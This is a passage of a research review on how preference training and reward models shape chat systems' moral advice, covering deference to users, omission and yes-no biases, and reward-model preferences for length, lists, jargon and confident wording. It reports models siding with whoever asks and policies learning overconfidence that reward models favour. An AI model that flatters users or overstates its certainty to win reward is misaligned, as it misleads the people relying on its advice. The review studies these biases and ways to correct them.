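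Isley and colleagues also measured deference separately from manner. They gave a model the same conflict twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person version, and compared how much blame it assigned. A score of 0.5 means that shifts in the user's favour are as common as shifts against her. The newest models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were not deferential on this test, though all three were considerably warmer than the Reddit comments. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so shifts in the user's favour outnumbered the others by 12 in every 100 conflicts. The test covers only one kind of pressure.

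Attempts to increase warmth can still increase deference. Simply telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models settled on an answer first and then rewrote it to be more receptive, they still became much warmer, but their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. Ordinary preference training lacks this safeguard because a single score rewards verdict and manner together. In the experiments with AI judges, the rubric for supportiveness produced the largest rise in inappropriate agreement, 6 points. Raters who reward warmth for good reasons could therefore end up with a policy that defers, although none of them preferred deference.

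Matched pairs could show whether a reward model has made this mistake. For each conflict, researchers would write equally warm answers that either clear or blame the person asking, then repeat this with the other party asking. Suppose that clearing the person at fault, rather than blaming her, changes the score by −0.8, and clearing the person she wronged changes it by +0.8. The average is zero, as expected if the reward model scores blame consistently regardless of who asks. If the changes were −0.2 and +1.4, the average would be 0.6, a bonus for siding with whoever asks. Repeating the test with warm and blunt versions of each answer would show how much tone alone affects the score.

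## Moral dilemmas about acting and not acting

Advice on a moral problem often comes down to whether the user should step in or leave things alone. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. A rater with this bias might prefer answers that recommend doing nothing, even where acting would do more good, and the chat system could then learn to recommend inaction.

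### Causing harm and allowing it

In a 1991 study, the psychologists Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron described a tennis player who wants a stronger opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version, he recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to; in another, the opponent picks the dish himself and the player keeps quiet. His aim and the result are the same in both, but many participants thought recommending the dish was worse. A year earlier, Ilana Ritov and Baron had found that people hesitate to vaccinate a child if the vaccine can itself do harm, even when the disease is more dangerous. Lee, Song and colleagues note in *OMIT the Action* (2026) that uncertainty about the vaccine's risk made people more reluctant.

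Omission bias may not be universal. *Small-scale utilitarianism* tested a horticultural population in Nicaragua with trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and found that this population probably doesn't have the bias. But trolley problems are a poor test of omission bias, because acting is usually the choice that saves more lives. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* notes that a participant who refuses to act may dislike acting, or may object to sacrificing anyone.

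Some philosophers think the distinction between doing harm and allowing it is sound. Philippa Foot argued that a driver hurrying to save five people may leave one other person to die, but may not run someone over on the way, even though one person dies in either case. Warren Quinn argued that people should have the main say over their own bodies and lives, and would lose it if others could harm them whenever the overall result was better. The distinction also limits what morality can demand, since without it, failing to give to a life-saving charity would be about as bad as killing. James Rachels objected with a story of two men who each stand to inherit from a young cousin. One drowns his cousin, and the other watches his cousin drown and does nothing. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders can reply that the distinction usually matters, even if malice outweighs it in this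 case.

A rater who favours inaction may therefore hold a defensible moral view. Her preference is a bias relative to her instructions only if she was told to judge by something else, such as which advice has the best consequences.

### Rewording the situation and rewording the question

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone torn between a work call and a roommate who needs help. Which choice requires acting depends on the situation, and which requires a "yes" depends on the question. The table shows the combinations of situation and question.

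| Situation | Question | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the call | Do you leave to help? | Not helping, by carrying on |
| Already on the call | Do you stay on the call? | Helping, by changing course |
| Already with the roommate | Do you go to the call? | Helping, by carrying on |
| Already with the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate? | Not helping, by changing course |

Someone who always prefers to carry on answers the four questions no, yes, no, yes, while someone drawn to the word "no" answers no to all four and so gives opposite advice about the same situation. A follower of Foot could defend a preference for carrying on, at least when both choices harm somebody. But no moral theory makes the right choice depend on how the question is worded, so the yes–no effect is a bias whatever the instructions are.

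Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) measured both effects in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the dilemmas came from history and earlier research and covered subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules does not explain the difference.

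404 Media reports its most precise figures on the omission effect for choices about helping others, such as whether to keep a job that one hates but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

The models showed both biases again in two more experiments, one using reworded dilemmas (474 participants) and the other using everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole (491 participants). In the Reddit conflicts, the difference between the "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

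"Amplified" in the paper's title means that the biases were larger in models than in survey participants, not that the models learned them from people. If ordinary people show so little of either effect in their own choices, raters would have to judge a chat system's advice by a different standard to pass either one on. That is possible, since a rater may think a machine should be cautious about telling people to intervene.

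### How much of the effect comes from the answer format

The lean towards "no" may have little to do with morality. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found it outside moral dilemmas too. In English, replacing neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were also sensitive to other labels, even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

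Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung's study, to separate several possible causes of the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest yes–no effect. When the prompt printed "yes" before "no", it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action if endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". When "no" came first, the gap implied by Huang's figures is 49 points. The average of the two, 70 points, is the effect of the word itself, and the remaining 21 points come from the order of the options. With neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", Sonnet had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting what the question proposed.

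With neutral labels, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether it asked about approving or opposing (0.42, where 1 is the maximum). On the usual test, the same model looked almost unbiased, with a gap of 8 points. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning showed only small effects of every kind. The general lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 therefore doesn't reliably describe current models.

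These tests all force the model to choose a word or a label. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the responses. The two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87). Raters and users mostly read advice in sentences, so the yes–no effect may matter less in practice than in experiments.

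A tendency to answer "no" complicates the measurement of omission bias. Lee and colleagues wrote 218 pairs of scenarios, including one about a badly injured deer. In one version a friend will kill the deer only if told to, and in the other the friend will kill it unless told to stop. A model that answers "no" both times counts as having omission bias. Since "no" means not acting in both versions, a model that said "no" to everything would score 100%, even if it had no preference between acting and not acting. Someone who accepts Foot's distinction might also coherently say "no" twice, because she would neither order a death nor actively prolong an animal's suffering.

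With that reservation, the rates for eight models ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The larger model had the lower rate in all three families tested. In the Llama family, for example, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Gemini was inconsistent despite its low rate, since it said "yes" to both versions 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues selected unusually hard scenarios, on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30% on these and 17% on a random sample.

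### Before and after chat training

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had "induced the biases". Cheung and colleagues are slightly more cautious in the abstract of the published paper, writing that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

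Centaur is a useful control because it was further trained on people's choices in experiments and did not acquire these biases. This shows that further training does not always produce them, and makes it less likely that the chat model got them by copying such choices.

The comparison does not separate the effect of preference data from that of supervised fine-tuning, because Meta trained the chat version in several rounds that combined supervised examples with direct preference optimization. Contractors' comparisons could have favoured cautious advice, or the supervised examples could have contained many refusals and warnings. Even testing Llama after each stage would not fully separate the two, because Meta used a reward model to select many of the answers in the supervised examples, so raters' preferences could have influenced both stages.

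The base model may also have had the same lean in a less visible form. Huang describes the chance that a model endorses an option by

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's opinion of the option, $m$ is the pull of the wording, with a sign that depends on which answer endorses the option, and $s$ is large when the model is indecisive. Suppose that a model has no opinion ($\theta = 0$) and a pull of $m = 0.2$. If $s$ is 1, changing the wording moves its answer between 45% and 55%. If $s$ is 0.2, the same pull moves it between 27% and 73%. Chat training could turn a gap of 10 points into one of 46 just by making the model more decisive. Comparing how often each version changes its answer cannot rule this out, but estimating $m$ and $s$ separately for each version could.

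*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared training stages for a different moral inconsistency, in which a model breaks a rule more readily when it acts than when it only judges the act. In OLMo 3, the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, at 1.5 percentage points. Preference optimization then moved the model's choices about 1 point towards the advantageous option, even when the model had nothing to gain. The gap was 4.1 points in the base model, but the researchers had to use a different prompt format for that model and warn against comparing this figure directly with the others. The same problem could affect Cheung's comparison, because base models are not trained to answer questions put to an assistant. Researchers could run Cheung's dilemmas on OLMo 3's published intermediate versions.

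### Five reward models on social judgements

In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested directly whether five public reward models, and two chat models used as scorers, favour questionable moral choices. They converted existing datasets on safety, morality, ethics and social bias into pairs of texts and checked which text each model scored higher. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The figures here are from the original version.

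The table's three middle columns give the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the text that the dataset marks as correct. Guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from 240 pairs of sentences about people at work that differ only in gender. These pairs have no correct answer, but an even-handed model should prefer the female version about half the time.

| Reward model | Safety | Moral Stories | ETHICS | Female version preferred |
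|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 6.9B | 54.1 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 23.8 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 55.3 | 56.5 | 58.1 | 41.3 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 66.9 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| Beaver 7B | 14.2 | 69.6 | 48.5 | 96.3 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 41.4 | 67.5 | 53.9 | 40.8 |

No reward model did well in every domain, and a good score in one domain did not predict a good score in another. Beaver was the best of the five on Moral Stories, where a character either follows or breaks a social norm, but it preferred the unsafe answer in 86% of safety pairs. Its low safety score may reflect the instructions given to its raters rather than a failure to learn from their judgements. Beaver's developers asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately and trained a different model on each set of judgements. A model trained only on helpfulness would have no reason to prefer a refusal to a detailed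 harmful answer.

Crowdworkers supplied most of the judgements in Moral Stories and ETHICS, so a "correct" label there mostly means what English-speaking crowdworkers considered acceptable. The safety pairs are synthetic, which avoids the instability of human harm ratings but makes the labels depend on how the dataset's creators defined harm. These labels are reasonable for clear cases, such as whether a weak excuse justifies breaking a promise, but they would do little to show which answer is right in a dilemma about whether to act, where thoughtful people disagree.

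Some low scores may come from the test format. Reward models learn to score answers to requests, but in one part of ETHICS they must pick the more pleasant of two situations, and in another they must match a character trait to a description. A model could do badly on these pairs and still score moral advice sensibly. In Moral Stories, the two actions also differ in their consequences, so a model might favor the action with the happier ending without taking the norm into account.

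### Avoiding stereotypes and staying relevant

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also report a trade-off between avoiding bias and attending to context. They observe it on StereoSet, a dataset that gives three possible continuations for each short context. In an invented example, the context introduces a software developer. In the first continuation he avoids parties, in the second he hosts them every week, and the third is about the price of oranges. A model that prefers the second or third continuation to the first avoids the stereotype, but preferring the third ignores the context.

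Ghazaryan and Dönmez report log-odds, which are converted to percentages here. When both continuations were relevant, the larger Pythia model chose the stereotype 61% of the time, RM-Gemma 59% and Beaver 50%. When the alternative was irrelevant, RM-Gemma chose the stereotype 77% of the time and Beaver 68%, presumably because the stereotype at least fitted the context. Qwen 1.5 7B, one of the two chat models, preferred the irrelevant continuation 62% of the time. Ghazaryan and Dönmez interpret this as stronger avoidance of stereotypes at the expense of relevance.

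This is weak evidence for a trade-off. Qwen is not a reward model, and it still favoured stereotypes overall when the alternative was relevant, so it may have been bad at judging relevance. Beaver did not favour stereotypes overall and still usually chose the relevant text. The trade-off is still a danger for anyone who trains on such pairs, because the dataset conversion marks the irrelevant continuation as preferred. A reward model trained on many of those labels could learn to reward changing the subject as a way to avoid giving offence.

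### The gap between the two studies

Together, the two studies do not show that omission bias passes from preference data through a reward model to a chat system. Cheung and colleagues found omission and yes–no biases in chat systems, and evidence that these appear after pretraining, but did not examine preference data or a reward model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found faults in reward models, but did not vary whether a choice required acting, trace the faults to particular labels or train a policy. A reward model's low score on ETHICS therefore cannot explain why a chat system advises someone to do nothing. Whether raters' omission bias affects their preference labels is also untested, because the classic experiments on omission bias did not ask people to compare two pieces of written advice.

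Researchers could use the four roommate questions to check a reward model for both biases by having it score two equally detailed answers to each question, one that recommends helping and one that recommends the call. Suppose the answer that recommends helping scores 0.6 higher than the other when helping means carrying on and 0.2 lower when it means changing course, however the question is worded. The bonus for inaction is then half the difference between these figures, 0.4, and the preference for helping is their average, 0.2. If the scores also changed with the wording, the reward model would have a yes–no bias too. Comparing reward models trained from the same base model on different labels would then show whether the labels were responsible.

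Even unbiased raters might leave both effects in place. A rater sees two answers to one prompt, and advice to stay on the call can look sensible on its own. A rater could notice the inconsistency only by also seeing the system's answer to the reworded question, which is normally in a separate comparison that may go to someone else. Maier similarly argues that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. To correct them through preference training, developers would have to show raters both versions of the question together, or reward the policy directly for giving consistent advice across them.

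## Length, lists, jargon and confident wording

A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right may go by their length, layout, vocabulary or tone. With two pieces of advice about a roommate, she can instead compare what they recommend.

### Why raters fall back on the surface

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed that people often put little effort into judging whether a message is valid and instead rely on cues such as its length, the number of arguments in it or the expertise of its author.

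How much people rely on surface cues depends on how much they know and care about the subject. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave students strong or weak arguments from a source with high or low expertise. Students whom the issue affected personally relied mainly on the quality of the arguments, while the others relied mainly on the source's expertise. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, found that people who already knew something about a subject also relied largely on argument quality. Paid raters often have neither the knowledge nor a personal stake, because they are reading a stranger's question about a subject they may never have studied. This is a drawback of using independent raters, although they seem harder to flatter than users.

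Irrelevant detail can mislead people even when they compare two texts side by side, as raters do. Weisberg and colleagues wrote good explanations of psychological findings, which gave a mechanism, and bad ones, which only restated the finding. They then added irrelevant neuroscience to some of each kind (*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*). According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people usually picked the good explanation over the bad one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In a follow-up, experts thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse, but other people rated explanations higher when they included it. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer longer explanations.

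Checking facts is also slow. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 per pair of AI answers to look for errors and told them to use Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. A second group scored the same answers for overall quality. Factual errors lowered their scores much less than refusals did, and they preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

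If these findings carry over to preference data, an answer's style should influence raters most in subjects they cannot judge, such as tax law for most crowdworkers, and least in subjects they know well. That would be a domain-specific bias, but none of the preference studies in this section tested for it by giving experts and lay people the same pairs of answers.

### Two rewrites for each matched pair

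In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models favour five features more than people do: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Long answers tend to contain more lists and information, so the researchers needed matched pairs of answers to isolate each feature's effect.

To make a pair for jargon, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer with more technical terms, and then rewrite that version in plain words. They compared the two rewrites, which had both been edited, and left out the original. A language model that edits a text also changes its rhythm and phrasing, so an original and a rewrite would differ in more than jargon.

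They then calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is that version's score minus the other's, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the majority of three people:

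$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - \mathbf{1}[\text{most people prefer that version}]\,\big|$$

A reward model and people can pick the longer answer equally often and still disagree on individual pairs. If the model picks the longer answer in five pairs out of ten and people pick it in the other five, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

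The researchers tested four reward models from the Gemma and Llama families, all trained on the public Skywork collection, using 100 human-judged pairs per feature. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they were nearly indifferent to jargon that people clearly disliked. They chose the answer with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Across all five features, reward models and people disagreed on an average of 39.4% of pairs.

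A disagreement rate needs a baseline, which is the rate expected if the reward model's choices were unrelated to people's. If the model chooses one version with probability $m$ and people choose it with probability $h$, the baseline is $m(1-h) + h(1-m)$. For jargon the baseline is 49% and the observed rate was above 50%, so the reward models' scores did not predict which uses of jargon people minded. For lists the baseline is 19% and the observed rate was about 13%. Most of the agreement on lists exists because both people and the reward models nearly always chose them.

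The result for vagueness is harder to interpret. The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, and their preferences differed from the human judgments on more than half of the pairs. But three of the researchers made those judgments, and they regarded a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear flaw. The questions were about research on language processing, so the researchers had good reason to do the judging themselves, but crowdworkers might have favoured the vague answers more often. In the published example, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points while the specific one is prose, so a reward model biased towards lists would score the vague answer higher even if vagueness had no effect.

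For the other features, participants had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per study. They probably read more carefully than someone who labels hundreds of pairs, so ordinary raters may tolerate padding and jargon more than these figures suggest.

### How much the training labels explain

To see where the preferences came from, the researchers looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These rates correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

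The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but people made few of them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the origin of every label in the collection.

| Part of the collection | What decided the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 7,221 | 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix | A rule about refusals | 6,709 | 8.2% |
| OffsetBias | GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10.4% |
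| Magpie | ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 72.6% |

Liu and colleagues also list WildGuardMix as human-labelled, which would bring the human share to 17%. But nobody compared the two answers in each WildGuardMix pair, because Liu and colleagues built the pairs by a fixed rule: a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and loses if it is harmless. The four reward models were trained on a slightly smaller version of the dataset without about 5,000 of the Magpie pairs, which raises the share of human ratings to about 9%. If the 2,500 pairs are a fair sample, people rated roughly 230 of them.

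The 65.5% figure therefore mostly describes ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, and Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a hand-chosen constant. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, where a numbered list may simply be a worked solution, and barely 1% are creative writing. The collection is public, so anyone could find out what raters preferred by counting lists and jargon in the HelpSteer2 pairs alone.

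The average correlations in the first section, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, come from the matched pairs. They measure how closely having more of a feature went with being preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this ignores that the two correlations have opposite signs.

The people whose judgments produced the −0.12 correlation did not label the Skywork data, so this comparison cannot show transfer. That requires comparing the reward models with their own training labels, for which the researchers calculated a separate correlation. It was positive for lists and jargon, which is consistent with transfer from labels to reward model, though a machine had supplied most of those labels. For length, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as among the people who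 judged the matched pairs, who chose the longer answer only a third of the time, so the reward models do not seem to have learned to favour length from their labels. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers used as judges without any Skywork training, also differed from people most on length and vagueness.

Showing amplification requires comparing the strength of a preference at two stages on the same pairs. The figures of −0.12 and +0.36 come from the same pairs, but they have opposite signs, so there is no shared preference to amplify. The rise from 65.5% for lists in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models doesn't show amplification either, because a reward model always gives the same text the same score. If two answers differ only in their layout, a bonus of 0.01 for lists makes the list win every time. A reward model that had learned exactly the log-odds of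 0.64 in the labels could therefore favor lists in 100% of such pairs without amplifying the preference. A fairer test would compare the average score gap on matched pairs with the log-odds in the labels.

### Confident wording in raters and labels

Raters might mistake confident wording for accuracy. To test this, Hosking and colleagues told several chat models to answer either authoritatively or as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions then looked for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

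| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they rest on about 60 answers per tone. The hesitant answers may also have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers' mistake is large. Suppose a rater spots an error in a hesitant answer 57% of the time and in an assertive one 9% of the time, which are the ratios of the crowdworkers' figures to the researchers' in the table. If both answers contain an error, and the rater chooses at random unless she spots an error in only one, she picks the assertive answer 74% of the time, which corresponds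 to a reward gap of 1.05 between two equally wrong answers.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. Asking raters to check for specific errors first made their overall scores reflect those errors slightly more closely.

The effect is weaker in real preference data. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets, one of them synthetic, for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. If hedging in one answer of a pair is independent of hedging in the other, a hedged answer beats an unhedged one 47% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.12. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters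 therefore slightly preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones.

A rater who cannot check the facts has good reason to prefer a confident answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models exam questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The preference is a bias only if the rater still prefers the confident answer when both are equally accurate. The datasets don't record accuracy, so they can't show whether this happens.

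A policy that learns to stop hedging can do harm even if it never claims certainty, because people can treat a plain answer as certain. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw the opening words of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

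### Confidence in reward models and policies

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant that had learned from those four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by answer openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means the plain version should win 99.7% of the time, compared with about 53% in the labels.

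This looks like strong amplification, but the reward model was scoring sentence fragments. *One Bias After Another*, the source of the sycophancy results in the section on false beliefs, reports a test of the same reward model (called DeBERTa in the tables) on complete answers. Given a wrong answer with and without a hedge, the model preferred the unhedged version 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the subject. That is still more often than one would expect from the labels, though the questions were also different.

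In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even when RewardBench marks that answer as the worse one in its pair. One of these reward models was ArmoRM, which supplied most of the Skywork labels.

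Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets hardly ever contain such confidence scores, so the raters' labels cannot have taught this preference directly. The reward models must have either taken it from their base models or extended a preference for confident wording to a format they had rarely seen.

The same study provides good evidence that this bias carries over from reward model to policy. After RLHF or direct preference optimization, the confidence scores that models gave their own answers clustered near the top of the scale. The scores were more spread out before this training. The researchers then corrected a reward model by training it on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. It learned to rate the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one if the answer had won its original comparison, and below it if the answer had lost.

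Policies trained against the corrected reward model were less overconfident than policies trained on the same prompts against the original one. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on school maths was 6.4 percentage points smaller than after ordinary RLHF, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The reward model was therefore responsible for part of the overconfidence. However, the correction depends on the labels, so if raters preferred an assertive wrong answer, it trains the reward model to treat high confidence as justified there.

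### Current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested DeBERTa and four newer reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. A Llama model wrote correct answers of about 171 words and wrong ones of about 184, then padded the correct answers to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

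The hedging penalty in the table comes from a separate test on four question sets. It is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer began by saying that the writer was not entirely sure. "Repaired" refers to a method explained below.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, repaired | Hedging penalty | Penalty, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
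| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

DeBERTa has the traditional bias toward longer answers. It could not tell right from wrong answers of equal length, but it preferred the right answer 84% of the time once that answer was longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and more often preferred a short wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Only the padded answers were rewritten, though, so some of the penalty may be for clumsiness or errors that the rewriting introduced. The double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff,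 and Fog* avoids this problem.

The earlier Skywork reward models in that study favoured longer answers, but they were judging everyday questions rather than maths. The newer ones may also treat length differently outside maths. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of task, score and length were positively correlated for all four newer models, at 0.27 to 0.47. Longer answers may deserve higher scores there, so this does not prove a bias. But a developer who measured length bias on maths alone could correct it in the wrong direction for other domains.

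Reward models' responses to hedging differ more clearly between domains. Given two copies of the same wrong answer, a good reward model should score the one that expresses doubt higher. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so for 63% of questions in PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, but for only 6% of school maths problems. Both copies gave the same answer and the hedge was always the same sentence, so the difference isn't explained by how strongly the model favoured the right answer. The other newer models scored the unhedged copy higher in every domain, most strongly in maths.

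The researchers also tested whether a reward model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. When the question listed its options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but by less than 4 points in the other three domains. This bias probably doesn't come from human raters, because reward models are seldom trained on multiple-choice questions.

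### Training on reversed pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with further training. For each feature, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and told GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, for example by padding a concise one. They then trained the reward model to score the original winner higher, so the training data included many pairs in which the padded answer lost. Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature were enough to change the scores noticeably.

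| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration over all five features, including agreement with the user, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only vagueness and jargon showed a clear improvement. For length, the reward models came closer to people's overall rate of choosing the longer answer, but they disagreed with people on nearly as many individual pairs as before.

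Lists show the danger of correcting a preference that was not excessive. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and the training pushed it below that level. The method trains reward models to penalize a feature wherever it appears, but people may want a list for a recipe and prose for a condolence letter. In each new pair, the better answer also lacks the feature and the worse one has it, so the new pairs include no good answers with the feature.

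One reward model can learn several corrections at once. Joint training on length, jargon and vagueness reduced the skew for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%, and the skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2%. It also lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues' repair leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and computes the score from them. The researchers collect this activity for answers with a feature and for answers without it, and subtract one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that represents the feature. They then remove that direction from the activity $h$ of every new answer before the model computes its score:

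$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the removal is complete, and a smaller value removes only part of the direction.

In an invented example, the activity consists of two numbers. The first measures quality, the second measures length, and the score is the first minus half the second. Two equally good answers have activity (2, 1) and (2, 3), so the shorter one scores 1.5 and the longer one 0.5. Setting the second number to zero gives both a score of 2. But if the second number also measured how thorough an answer was, that information would be lost too.

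The repair closed most of the gap between concise and padded answers in three of the four newer models and nearly removed the hedging penalty in all four (see the table of current reward models). It also made the reward for hedging more sensible. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred an unhedged correct answer to a hedged one on 99% of the PlausibleQA questions it would have got right and 87% of those it would have got wrong. Afterwards, these figures fell to 74% and 23%, so the model usually preferred the hedged answer only on questions it would have got wrong.

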